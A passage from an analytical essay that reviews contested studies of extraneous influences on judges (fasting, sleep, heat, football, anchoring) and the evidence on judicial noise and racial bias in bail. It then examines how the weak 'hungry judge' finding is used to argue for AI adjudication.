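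The Ramadan study raises questions similar to those about the parole study. Random assignment decides which judge hears a case but not when, so lawyers who expect mercy in Ramadan could try to have their weaker cases heard then. In Pakistan, most prosecutors and witnesses fast as well, and a prosecution may fail because a witness stays at home. Daily News Egypt's *Ramadan fasting is related with leniency in legal system* (2023) reports more than 372,000 cases from India but only about 5,800 from Pakistan, or roughly six for each Pakistani judge. If cases were spread evenly over the year, fewer than 500 of the Pakistani ones fell in Ramadan. The Pakistani estimate must therefore be much less certain than the Indian one, although Mehmood calls the effects in the two countries remarkably similar.

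The size of the effect is at least believable. A 40 per cent increase would raise an acquittal rate of 20 per cent, for example, to 28 per cent. Using the formula from the parole dispute, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.24, far below the 1.96 that Lakens thought hunger could not produce.

Even if the finding is right, it does not fit the argument from human bias well. Mehmood and colleagues report that fasting judges' decisions were appealed and reversed less often, and that the extra acquittals did not increase reoffending. On that evidence, judges may have decided better during the fasting month, and a program trained on the other eleven months would learn to be too harsh. The finding would be evidence of noise rather than bias, since a defendant's chances would depend on the month of the hearing.

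### Lost sleep

In the United States, clocks go forward on a Sunday in spring and most people lose some sleep. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, used this as a natural experiment on federal judges. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*, they reasoned that people short of sleep weigh risks badly and react more strongly to anything negative. From records for 1992 to 2003, they estimated that prison sentences were about 5 per cent longer on the Monday after the change than on the Mondays before and after it, which would add three months to a five-year sentence.

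In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018), the legal scholar Holger Spamann re-analysed the data and showed that the published figure did not come from the statistical model Cho and colleagues had described in their article. The model they described is better in theory but gives no significant result. The published model also gives a much smaller and non-significant effect once the judge's decision whether to send the defendant to prison at all is taken into account. Spamann found no trace of the effect in new data from 2004 to 2016.

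The last point is the most damaging because it does not depend on which model is right. The first result could also have been an accident. The original period contains thousands of sentences but only about twelve sleepy Mondays, so a few unusual cases on some of those days could shift the average. The later years roughly doubled the number of Mondays and provide no evidence for the effect.

### Temperature

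Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and decisions*, studied about 207,000 asylum cases that US immigration judges completed between 2000 and 2004. When the day was 10°F (about 5.6°C) warmer, the judges made 6.55 per cent fewer decisions in the applicant's favour, a fall of about one percentage point, even though they sat in air-conditioned rooms. Heyes and Saberian also found that a California board granted parole less often on warm days.

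Spamann checked this study too, in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”* (2022), and found mistakes in the data. Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from the wrong place. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had readings from Arlington, Texas. The daytime temperatures were averages over the wrong hours, because nobody had converted Greenwich time to local time. In 27 per cent of the cases, the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned the claim, and Heyes and Saberian had counted these as refusals. With these errors corrected, about a third of the effect remained, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a much larger set of cases from 1990 to 2019, warm days went with slightly more grants of asylum.

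In their reply, *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted several of the corrections and acknowledged that the result did not extend to other years. They still described the main results as "qualitatively unchanged". The results were unchanged because Heyes and Saberian had now left out all applicants from China, about a quarter of the cases.

| Analysis | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
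|---|---|---|---|
| Heyes and Saberian, 2000–04, as published | 206,924 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Spamann, 2000–04, errors corrected | 138,938 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Heyes and Saberian's correction, without Chinese applicants | 82,872 | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| The same correction, with Chinese applicants | 109,798 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| Spamann, 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

As a rough rule, an estimate counts as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimate in the last row is large enough, but Spamann does not conclude that heat makes judges kinder. A few large courts supply most of the cases, and one month's weather resembles the next month's. A method that accounts for both gives an interval that just includes zero.

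The dispute therefore came down to whether it was right to leave out the Chinese applicants. David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the exchange in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025). Heyes and Saberian had argued that many Chinese applicants came under special rules for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation. Roodman took this to mean that judges had less discretion in such cases, so the weather had less room to sway them. But one judge never granted Chinese applicants asylum, while another did so 90 per cent of the time. And when Roodman applied Heyes and Saberian's own method to the Chinese cases alone, he found markedly more grants on warm days. If judges had lacked discretion, the weather should have had no effect.

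Roodman sided with Spamann and extended the California analysis. In the parole board's decisions from 2012 to 2015, the corrected estimate was a fall of 3.6 percentage points for every 10°F. In the decisions from 2016 to 2019, it was 0.4, with a standard error of 0.8. Spamann had examined more than 390,000 federal sentences and found no effect of temperature on whether judges sent offenders to prison or for how long.

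The original claim about American asylum judges has failed, but heat may still matter in other courts. Roodman lists a study from Texas in which judges dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences on days above 90°F, and one from India in which convictions rose with temperature. A third, from New South Wales, found essentially no effect. None of the three has had the scrutiny that the asylum study received.

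### Football

Doleac's remark that rulings depend on the local football team rests on research of this kind. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied 9,234 cases from 1996 to 2012 in which 209 juvenile court judges in Louisiana sentenced young first offenders. The Louisiana State University (LSU) football team has a devoted following in the state, and the researchers used bookmakers' predictions to identify its unexpected results. In the week after LSU lost a game it was expected to win by at least four points, sentences were about 32 days longer, or 6 per cent of the average of 514 days. Judges were no more likely to choose custody over probation. Unexpected wins made no clear difference, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close.

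This design is better than most because the result of a game is close to random once the bookmakers' prediction is taken into account. The result also cannot affect which young people come to court that week, since they entered the system about two months earlier. Other well-known teams' results had no effect, and neither did LSU's game the following week. The effect was stronger among judges who took their first degree at LSU, as one would expect if disappointment caused it. It fell mostly on Black defendants, which would be a serious injustice if the finding holds.

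Its weakness is that LSU had only 14 such losses in the whole period, and judges passed 781 sentences in the weeks that followed. Eren and Mocan say the result holds when they allow for similarities between sentences passed in the same week, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 58 days. There seems to be no outside re-analysis, which would be harder to carry out because the researchers needed special permission to see the juvenile records.

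The closest study to a second test uses professional football. *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2019), a draft paper, analysed 1.5 million decisions by US immigration and federal judges. On the day after their city's team lost, immigration judges refused an extra 1.4 per cent of asylum petitions and federal judges gave prison sentences 0.6 per cent longer. (The paper's introduction reports more prison sentences instead of longer ones.) The asylum effect appeared only among applicants without a lawyer.

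These results agree with the Louisiana study in direction, but the effect is only a tenth as large, at 0.6 per cent rather than 6 per cent. Chen and Loecher suggest that juvenile court judges may be less professional than federal judges. Another possibility is that the Louisiana figure is too high. That study had so few upset losses that an effect had to reach about 26 days to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.6 per cent, or three days, most studies of that size would find no significant effect, and the few that did would overstate it at least eightfold.

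Chen and Loecher's figures are open to doubt. They also report that bad weather sways judges about as much as a football defeat, but Spamann found no effect of weather in records that largely overlap with theirs. Spamann does not reject all findings of this kind, and wrote a 2014 paper with Chen that linked asylum decisions to football results. A small effect of football on some judges is plausible, but it would change perhaps one asylum decision in a hundred, and only after a defeat.

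### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. In the best-known legal demonstration, *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and asked them to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine. Participants said whether the sentence, in months, should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled nine chose just under eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose just over five.

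Other research on anchoring in legal decisions supports this experiment, which on its own would deserve as much suspicion as the others. It involved a few dozen people and an imaginary defendant, and no court asks a judge to compare a sentence with a dice roll. In 2021 Bystranowski and colleagues published a meta-analysis of many experiments on anchoring in legal decisions and found an effect overall. Teichman and Zamir, who review behavioural research on the courts, draw on work by many separate teams on damages claims, personal bankruptcy and real juries. The title of one of these papers, on personal injury verdicts, sums up its result as "The more you ask for the more you get".

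Anchoring also has two advantages over the other effects in this section. Experimenters can choose the number at random, which rules out confounding, and the cause is large enough to explain the effect. The law rarely sets an exact sentence for a theft or an exact award for a broken leg, so someone who has to name a figure will look for a starting point, and any number mentioned can serve as one. No comparable account explains how the outdoor temperature would affect decisions made in an air-conditioned courtroom.

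The dice are therefore the most memorable evidence for anchoring but far from the best. They also misrepresent how anchoring works in court, where the numbers usually come from a prosecutor or a claimant and carry some information about the case. It is partly reasonable for a judge to move towards such a number, but moving too far does harm. If prosecutors always speak first and always ask for a lot, the result is bias towards long sentences, and if their demands vary with their temperament, the result is noise. A language model may not resist the same pull, since numbers in its instructions can sway it too.

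### Why findings of this kind often fail

Court records carry a date and a place, so researchers can easily test them against one irrelevant factor after another, such as the weather, football results or the phases of the moon. Heyes and Saberian's asylum analysis contained six measures of weather and three of air pollution. If none of nine unrelated measures had any influence, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Roodman notes that in related studies Heyes and Saberian had presented pollution as the cause and treated temperature as background, and that here they did the reverse. A researcher who sees one strong result among nine will naturally write about that one, without any intent to deceive.

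Roodman retells an old joke with the same lesson. In 1957 the biologist LaMont Cole published five days of hourly readings of a unicorn's metabolism. The readings were random numbers and showed no daily rhythm. Cole then averaged them over 23 hours instead of 24, on the grounds that the moon rises later each night, and smoothed the result. The smoothed data showed a clear rhythm, with a peak at three in the morning.

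Researchers can also choose which outcome to measure. Harshness, for example, can mean more prison sentences or longer ones. Cho and colleagues' result weakened when Spamann counted both, and Eren and Mocan found an effect on the length of sentences but not on custody. Often an effect in either direction could fit the theory. Andersson and colleagues point out that a tired nurse might make shorter calls by asking less, or longer ones by thinking more slowly, and that either could be taken afterwards as a sign of fatigue. They therefore did not treat call length as a test of the theory. Tired nurses' calls were slightly shorter in one comparison and slightly longer in the other.

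Studies that find nothing are less likely to reach readers, because researchers may not write them up and editors may not want them. The null result from New South Wales appeared in *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*, a journal that exists because such papers are hard to place elsewhere. In the ABA Journal article *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*, Mocan said, "Frankly we didn’t think we would find anything". If they had found nothing, few people outside economics would have heard of the study. Roodman calls all such selection "filtration" and stresses that it can happen at any stage, from research assistant to editor, without anyone intending it. Heyes has done important work documenting the problem in economics.

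Filtration also explains why so many of these effects are too large for their supposed cause. In a small or noisy study, only a large estimate is statistically significant, so the published estimates are mostly ones inflated by chance. They tend to shrink when more data are added, as happened with the sleepy Mondays and with heat. A single dramatic figure from a short run of records is therefore a poor estimate of how biased judges are, even when the researchers made no mistakes.

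## What is well established about human inconsistency and error

Defenders of automation can set aside the hungry judge study and rely on better evidence. That evidence shows that a defendant's treatment depends on which judge hears the case, and that bail judges in New York City released Black defendants less often than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. In separate research since the 1950s, simple formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts.

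### Judges who read the same file

The most direct way to measure noise is to give the same case to many people. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, who had set up the experiment to examine their own practice. Over six weeks, most of them received close to thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and chose a sentence for each. The first twenty came from real cases and represented the courts' ordinary work.

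| File | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Case 4 | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Case 7 | 2 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 1 year's probation |
| Case 17 | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

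These gaps reflect disagreement among many of the judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In Case 1, twelve judges chose 15 years or more and another twelve chose 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. Parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served, but the defendant in Case 1 would still have become eligible after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

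Almost all of the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained this. Experienced judges disagreed as much as new ones.

Judges may sentence real defendants differently from invented ones. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges about sixteen invented cases and warned that such figures indicate disagreement but do not measure it precisely. Each case consisted of seven facts, so the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. But neither study measured how much a single judge's sentences vary when the judge sees the same case twice, which would add to the total inconsistency.

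### Why random assignment gives stronger evidence

Court records show what judges do with real defendants, but two judges rarely sentence the same person, so a judge who is harsher on average may simply have had more serious cases. Random assignment rules this out. When a court assigns cases by lottery and each judge receives hundreds, the judges' defendants will be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. Any large difference in outcomes must then come from the judges.

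The Israeli parole boards did not hear cases in random order. A random order would have spread the prisoners without lawyers evenly over each session, even if no researcher had thought of them. Filtration is also less of a worry when comparing judges, because the judge who heard the case is one obvious thing to examine.

In New York City, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail depends partly on which bail judge is on duty, which is set by a rotating calendar. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, analysed 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. For each case, they calculated how lenient the judge had been towards all the other defendants, compared with colleagues in the same courtroom and shift. Each extra percentage point of leniency raised the defendant's chance of release by 0.96 percentage points. Because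 a judge's record with other defendants predicted the outcome, the differences between judges were not accidental.

The assignment is not perfectly random, because judges can ask for particular days or shifts. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared only judges who worked the same kind of shift in the same courtroom and month. They found no statistically significant evidence that lenient judges received different defendants, although the result was closer to significance for Black defendants than for white ones.

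Differences between judges' average sentences understate how much judges disagree. A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits, even if they disagree about every defendant. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback therefore call the differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg" compared with what experiments on identical cases reveal. They examined federal sentences from before and after national guidelines limited judges' discretion and found that the guidelines significantly reduced the differences between judges, so courts can reduce noise without giving the decision to a machine.

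Large gaps remained decades later, after the Supreme Court had made the guidelines advisory. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research centre that collects federal court records, compares judges within the same courthouse. TRAC found that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the 159 courthouses, by more than five years in five of them, and not at all in seven. These figures are weaker evidence than the New York ones because special circumstances, such as an unusual caseload, may account for some of the gaps.

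All of this is evidence of noise. It shows that outcomes depend partly on who happens to decide the case, and in the sentencing experiment this could change a sentence by years. It supports premises 1 and 2 of the argument from human bias only if "bias" includes inconsistency. It does not establish whether judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient, or whether an AI system would do better.

### Racial disparities in bail decisions

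The New York study also provides evidence of bias in the strict sense. Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. After allowing for the court and the time of the hearing, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

That gap alone does not prove unequal treatment, because it could reflect a difference in risk. The law allows judges to detain people who are likely to miss court and, in most states, people who are likely to commit a crime. A fair comparison requires white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, but nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved.

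Arnold and colleagues first imagined a judge who releases everyone. Because judges receive similar defendants, the share of this judge's defendants who later missed court or were rearrested would equal the true rate for all defendants. No real judge is that lenient, but some come close. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the trend to the point where the judge releases everyone. They did this separately for white and Black defendants. They could then use the two overall rates to reweight the released defendants so that the groups were comparable in risk.

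Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained, meaning that judges released about four more white defendants than Black defendants out of every hundred in each group. The other 2.6 points reflected differences in risk. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 87 per cent of the judges contributed to the disparity.

The result depends on extending the trend correctly, though several ways of doing so gave similar estimates. It also depends on how misconduct is measured. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant is more likely to be rearrested for the same behaviour, and the method will count that as higher risk. The true disparity could then be larger than the estimate.

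For one city and period, this is good evidence for premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is still open, partly because of what caused the disparity. Arnold and colleagues found signs of racial bias, meaning prejudice or false beliefs about a group, but also of statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses accurate information about group averages against an individual. Software that has no prejudice can still discriminate statistically, even without data on race, if it uses a defendant's criminal record, which earlier policing may have shaped. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by the same researchers (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull), adapts their method to test software.

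### Experts and simple rules

Evidence that judges err does not show that another method would err less. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, an expert forms an overall impression from the information about a person. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the statistical prediction was about as accurate as the clinician's or better.

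The equation can be very simple. Collins, in *Noise*, describes a rule of this kind for a lender:

1. Choose six to eight facts that obviously bear on repayment, such as the applicant's assets, revenues and debts.
2. Convert each fact to a standard score, which shows how far the applicant is from the average of past applicants.
3. Average the scores, counting debts as negative.
4. Rank the applicants and decide in advance what happens to each range, such as refusing the bottom 30 per cent.

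The main advantage of a rule like this is consistency rather than special insight into lending. It treats the same application the same way every time, which experts often fail to do. According to Collins, when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Software developers who estimated the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71 per cent.

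By the end of the century, researchers had far more comparisons. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. That is accurate, but many of the results were ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, found that the rules were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis. The two roughly tied in about half, and on average the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, says experts won in no more than 5 per cent of cases, slightly below the 6 to 16 per cent found in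 2000.

When a rule and human judgement perform equally well, the rule can still be preferable because it is usually cheaper and easier to check, but that is an argument about cost rather than human error. Sunstein, a legal scholar who favours wider use of algorithms, concedes in a lecture on the Blog of the APA that even when algorithms are better than people, they are "usually not spectacularly superior". Some outcomes depend so much on chance and on other people's later choices that no method predicts them well.

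This research is the best support for premise 4 because it compared people's and rules' predictions with the same outcomes. It also lends premise 3 some support, since a rule with equally bad errors of its own would not have matched or beaten the experts so often. But the rules were mostly simple equations, unlike an LLM that reads a whole file and writes a verdict. The studies also concerned predictions, such as how a patient would fare, while a court has to decide what a defendant deserves as well as what the defendant will do. Even when a rule made the final prediction, people often supplied some of its data. Grove and Meehl list interviewers' ratings among the data that a rule may combine.

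### *Noise* and its critics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein popularised much of this evidence in *Noise* (2021). They argue that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, even though noise often does as much harm.

Their best-known example comes from an insurance company, and Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of it. The company wrote realistic cases in which financial firms wanted insurance against fraud, and about fifty underwriters, whose job was to set such prices, each priced a case. Noise was measured as the difference between two underwriters' prices divided by the average of the two prices. If one underwriter says $200 and the other $400, the difference is $200, the average is $300 and the noise is 67 per cent.

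*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55 per cent between underwriters' prices for the same case, and 43 per cent between the figures set by claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. Around an average price of $10,000, a 55 per cent gap means one underwriter asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750. Most executives expect a gap of about 10 per cent. An earlier article by Kahneman and three colleagues, which Collins summarises, gives average noise of 48 per cent at one financial firm and 60 per cent at another. Experience did not seem to reduce it.

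Such an audit does not require knowing the correct price, since two very different prices for the same policy cannot both be the best one. But without the correct price, the audit cannot detect bias, because all fifty underwriters could agree perfectly and still charge far too little.

The economist John Kay (2021) objects in *Book Review* that many judgments have no single correct answer. Criminal sentences serve several purposes, including deterrence, retribution and reform, and reasonable judges give them different weights. A difference between two sentences therefore does not prove that either judge made a mistake, and the average of all judges' sentences is not necessarily right. An insurer's best price depends on what competitors will charge as well as the chance of a claim, because an insurer that prices a risk too low will tend to win that customer. Kay also thinks that some variation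 is useful, because people learn by trying different things.

Kay is right that noise should not automatically count as error. But the fact that two sentences are both defensible does not justify choosing between them by a rotating calendar, especially when one is three years and the other is twenty. Broad differences of philosophy do not easily explain the results of the sentencing experiment either. If some judges had believed in deterrence and others in reform, one might expect the first group to be consistently harsher, but few judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge also tested particular points of dispute by giving half the judges a slightly different version of ten files. For example, the defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and been convicted at trial in the other. The judges disagreed about some of these issues, but settling them would have done little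 to reduce the overall disparity.

Other critics agree that inconsistent judgment is an important topic but attack the book's evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, agrees with Sood that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of weak studies. One example is a claim that people choose differently when a menu prints the calories to the left of the dish, supported by a reversed effect among readers of Hebrew. Gelman also complains more broadly that the book ignores noise in behavioural research, which is itself a product of human judgment.

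*Cutting through the noise*, Brill's review of *Noise*, opens with a finding about football defeats that matches the one in Chen and Loecher's doubtful draft paper. The case against *Noise* is therefore strongest where the book relies on research on extraneous factors. The sentencing experiment and the insurance audit do not depend on any theory about what makes people inconsistent, so their results would still hold if that research turned out to be wrong.

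### From noise to algorithms

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that using algorithms should reduce errors, because bias and noise both cause errors and algorithms eliminate noise. He cites bail decisions, where an algorithm predicted misconduct better than judges did, but accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination that has affected their data or the outcome they predict. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, thinks its strongest implication is that computers will take over in more fields, because reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave like machines.

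Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, disputes that algorithms eliminate noise. If two clerks record the same defendant's history differently, even a perfectly consistent program will give different scores. Some systems also have randomness built in, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

Even a machine with no noise may be less accurate than the people it replaces. The usual way to combine the two kinds of error is

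mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, because the deviations average to zero, so the terms that multiply bias by deviation cancel out.

Suppose an insurance claim will eventually cost £100,000. Human adjusters estimate £102,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £8,000, so their bias is £2,000 and their noise is £8,000. A machine estimates £110,000 every time, so its bias is £10,000 and its noise is zero. If the company averages the estimates of four adjusters working independently, the bias stays at £2,000, but the noise is divided by the square root of four and falls to £4,000.

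| Who estimates | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| A perfectly consistent machine | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The average of four independent people | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Consistency therefore does not guarantee accuracy. The machine has none of the adjusters' noise but still does worse than one of them, because it makes the same large mistake every time. It would beat a single adjuster if its bias were below about 8.2, the square root of 68, but it would need a bias below about 4.5 to beat the four.

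Kay complains about the choice in *Noise* to measure error by its square, which gives large misses extra weight. Squaring can change a ranking, but here the ranking is the same without it. If the adjusters' errors follow a bell curve, one adjuster misses by about 6.6 on average, the machine by 10 and the four adjusters together by about 3.6.

The table also shows that replacing people is only one way to remove noise. A fair test of premise 4 should compare the machine with one person and, where an organisation could afford them, with several people working together. Averaging does not remove shared bias, however, so no number of adjusters would bring the score below 4. It also works less well if the adjusters influence one another or rely on the same misleading clue. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, four of them would score 44 instead of 20.

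Regularly consulting colleagues may not make people consistent when they judge alone, so they also have to combine their judgments in each case. Some of the judges in the sentencing experiment sat in a district that used sentencing councils, in which judges discuss a case before one of them passes sentence. These judges worked alone in the experiment, and Partridge and Eldridge found enough disagreement among them to doubt that the councils had given them a common approach.

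## How a weak finding distorts the case for automation

Writers who favour automation have good evidence of human inconsistency and could leave out the hungry judge study. Many still include it, often as Doleac did, to answer the worry that an algorithm may be biased. Chatziathanasiou wrote *Beware the Lure of Narratives* to show what goes wrong when writers cite the study, which he calls part of "AI lore". He lists fourteen works that refer to it: eight scholarly works, four policy papers and two opinion pieces. One of the policy papers is about AI and human rights, and another is about the New Zealand government's use of AI.

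The list contains chosen examples, so it cannot show what share of the literature relies on the study. Chatziathanasiou also names two authors who do mention the critiques, and grants that quite a few of those who cite the effect take the risks of AI seriously. Google Scholar counted 1,415 citations of the study by October 2021, but these come from every field, and most may have nothing to do with AI.

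### Why people trusted the study

Few lawyers have the training to check a statistical study, so they look at where it was published and who vouches for it. This one appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading scientific journal, and Kahneman described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* the same year. The two endorsements were not independent, because Kahneman had also been the paper's "prearranged editor" at the journal, under a procedure that the journal later abolished.

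The story was also familiar, because people had long joked that a ruling depends on what the judge had for breakfast. *Le juge et son estomac*, by Gaye-Palettes, traces the joke's history. Nineteenth-century American newspapers blamed judges' digestion for rulings they found intolerable. From the 1930s, critics used the joke against the legal realists, who held that legal rules alone do not explain how judges decide, although most realists had distanced themselves from the joke. Danziger and colleagues presented their study as a test of this caricature, and Gaye-Palettes thinks the joke won them publicity that a paper about the timing of breaks would not have had. Psychologists, economists and doctors treat the study as research on mental depletion, while journalists and lawyers treat it as research on breakfast. The lawyers therefore took up the version with less support, since nobody had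 measured the judges' hunger.

Familiarity is a poor guide to whether hunger makes judges harsher, because people have also believed the opposite. In 1747 the French philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie wrote that a fasting judge is more merciful than a well-fed one. If the Israeli judges had been more lenient before lunch, that result would also have confirmed an old intuition.

### Problem gerrymandering

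Gerrymandering means drawing electoral boundaries so that a favoured party wins. Chatziathanasiou uses "problem gerrymandering" to mean choosing the facts that make up a problem so that a favoured remedy looks necessary. Lawyers in court also select the facts that suit them, but an opponent responds to their account. Chatziathanasiou does not accuse everyone who cites the study of gerrymandering the problem on purpose.

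A writer's choice of facts can steer the reader even when each fact is true. Focusing on the courts' backlog makes more judges look like the answer, while focusing on the Second Circuit sentencing experiment favours guidelines. The hungry judge finding is especially convenient for a writer who favours software, because computers don't get hungry and the finding leaves out faults that judges and computers might share.

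Chatziathanasiou imagines that Israeli legislators had read the study and handed release decisions to an algorithm. Chatziathanasiou writes that they would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem. This is slightly overstated, because part of the decline in favourable rulings may be a real effect of case order. But the legislators would have expected the algorithm to eliminate a fall of 65 percentage points, and would have accepted risks in proportion to that benefit.

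### The hungry judge in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers still use the finding, and those who know of the critiques tend to put them in the notes. In a speech on the Inforrm blog, for example, McCallum states the finding without qualification and gives a warning only in a footnote. In summarising the speech a day later, Downes wrote that AI does not let "things like the time of day" colour its judgments, and left out the warning.

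*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) is a much more careful work that follows the same pattern. Arbel and Hoffman, both law professors, propose that courts use LLMs to help work out what a contract would have said about a point it omits. To answer the worry that models are unreliable, they write that decades of research show human judgment varies with mental energy, mood, temperature, time of day and the sequence of cases just decided. Their footnote cites the parole study and the Louisiana football study, and then the reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard. Someone who reads only the main text would not learn that the parole finding is disputed.

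Other writers cite such findings without warning that they are contested. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) lists heat and "neural fatigue" among the influences on judges when it sets out the benefits of legal AI. Hietsch's talk *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*, which draws on research from 2026, presents the "notorious" hungry-judge effect as established fact.

A writer can easily show that judges are biased without citing the parole study. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI and judges in criminal justice. Its list of judges' biases includes anchoring, hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as predictable once it has happened) and bias against members of other groups. It cites several studies for each, but not the parole study.

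### An inflated error rate

Citing the study makes human judges look less accurate than the evidence warrants. Suppose sound evidence shows that human judges err in 10 per cent of a certain type of case, and an AI system errs in 18 per cent of the same cases. The estimate for human judges leaves out hunger, so a ministry adds an allowance for it. If the ministry takes the famous effect at face value and adds 15 percentage points, its estimate of human error rises to 25 per cent and the AI looks 7 points better. If the true effect is 1 point, human error is 11 per cent and the AI is 7 points worse.

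| Assumed effect of hunger | Human errors per 1,000 cases | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Result of switching to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 250 | 180 | 70 fewer errors |
| 8 points | 180 | 180 | No change |
| 1 point | 110 | 180 | 70 more errors |
| None | 100 | 180 | 80 more errors |

The AI is the same in each row. The ministry's choice depends only on whether the effect is larger or smaller than 8 points. A ministry that guessed wrong would cause 70 extra errors in every thousand cases while believing it had prevented 70.

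A cautious ministry might admit that it does not know which figure is right. If it gives the 15-point effect a probability *p* and the 1-point effect the rest, the human error it should expect, in per cent, is

25*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 + 14*p*

This exceeds the AI's 18 per cent only if *p* is more than one half. On these numbers, the study can justify the switch only if it is more likely right than wrong, so a footnote that calls it "contested" matters to the decision.

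The ministry could also count the effect twice, whatever its size. If researchers measured the 10 per cent on ordinary working days, that figure already includes any errors judges made because they were hungry, so the ministry should add nothing. An allowance makes sense only if the researchers measured rested judges, for example in a morning experiment.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the parole data either. The Israeli judges granted 36 per cent of requests overall, about 65 per cent at the start of a session and almost none at the end. If the rate at the start was right, the boards wrongly refused at least 29 of every 100 prisoners, but if the rate at the end was right, they wrongly granted parole to about 36. The original study has no data on reoffending that could show which rate was right.

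### The wrong fault

Even a ministry that knows the right error rate can misunderstand what causes the errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. A court that blamed hunger would look for its errors among the last cases before lunch, but these errors could occur at any hour. If a salesman promised that a program never gets hungry, the court still would not know whether the program gives the charge its proper weight.

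Hietsch conflates two different faults. After mentioning the hungry judge, Hietsch turns to an experiment in which researchers at the University of Haifa gave the same fictional criminal cases to 123 retired judges and several LLMs. The judges' sentences varied widely, while the LLMs' were much more consistent. This is direct evidence of disagreement between judges, and it resembles the results of the 1974 sentencing experiment. The hungry-judge effect, if it exists, is a change in one judge over the course of a day, so preventing hunger would not have made the 123 judges agree with each other.

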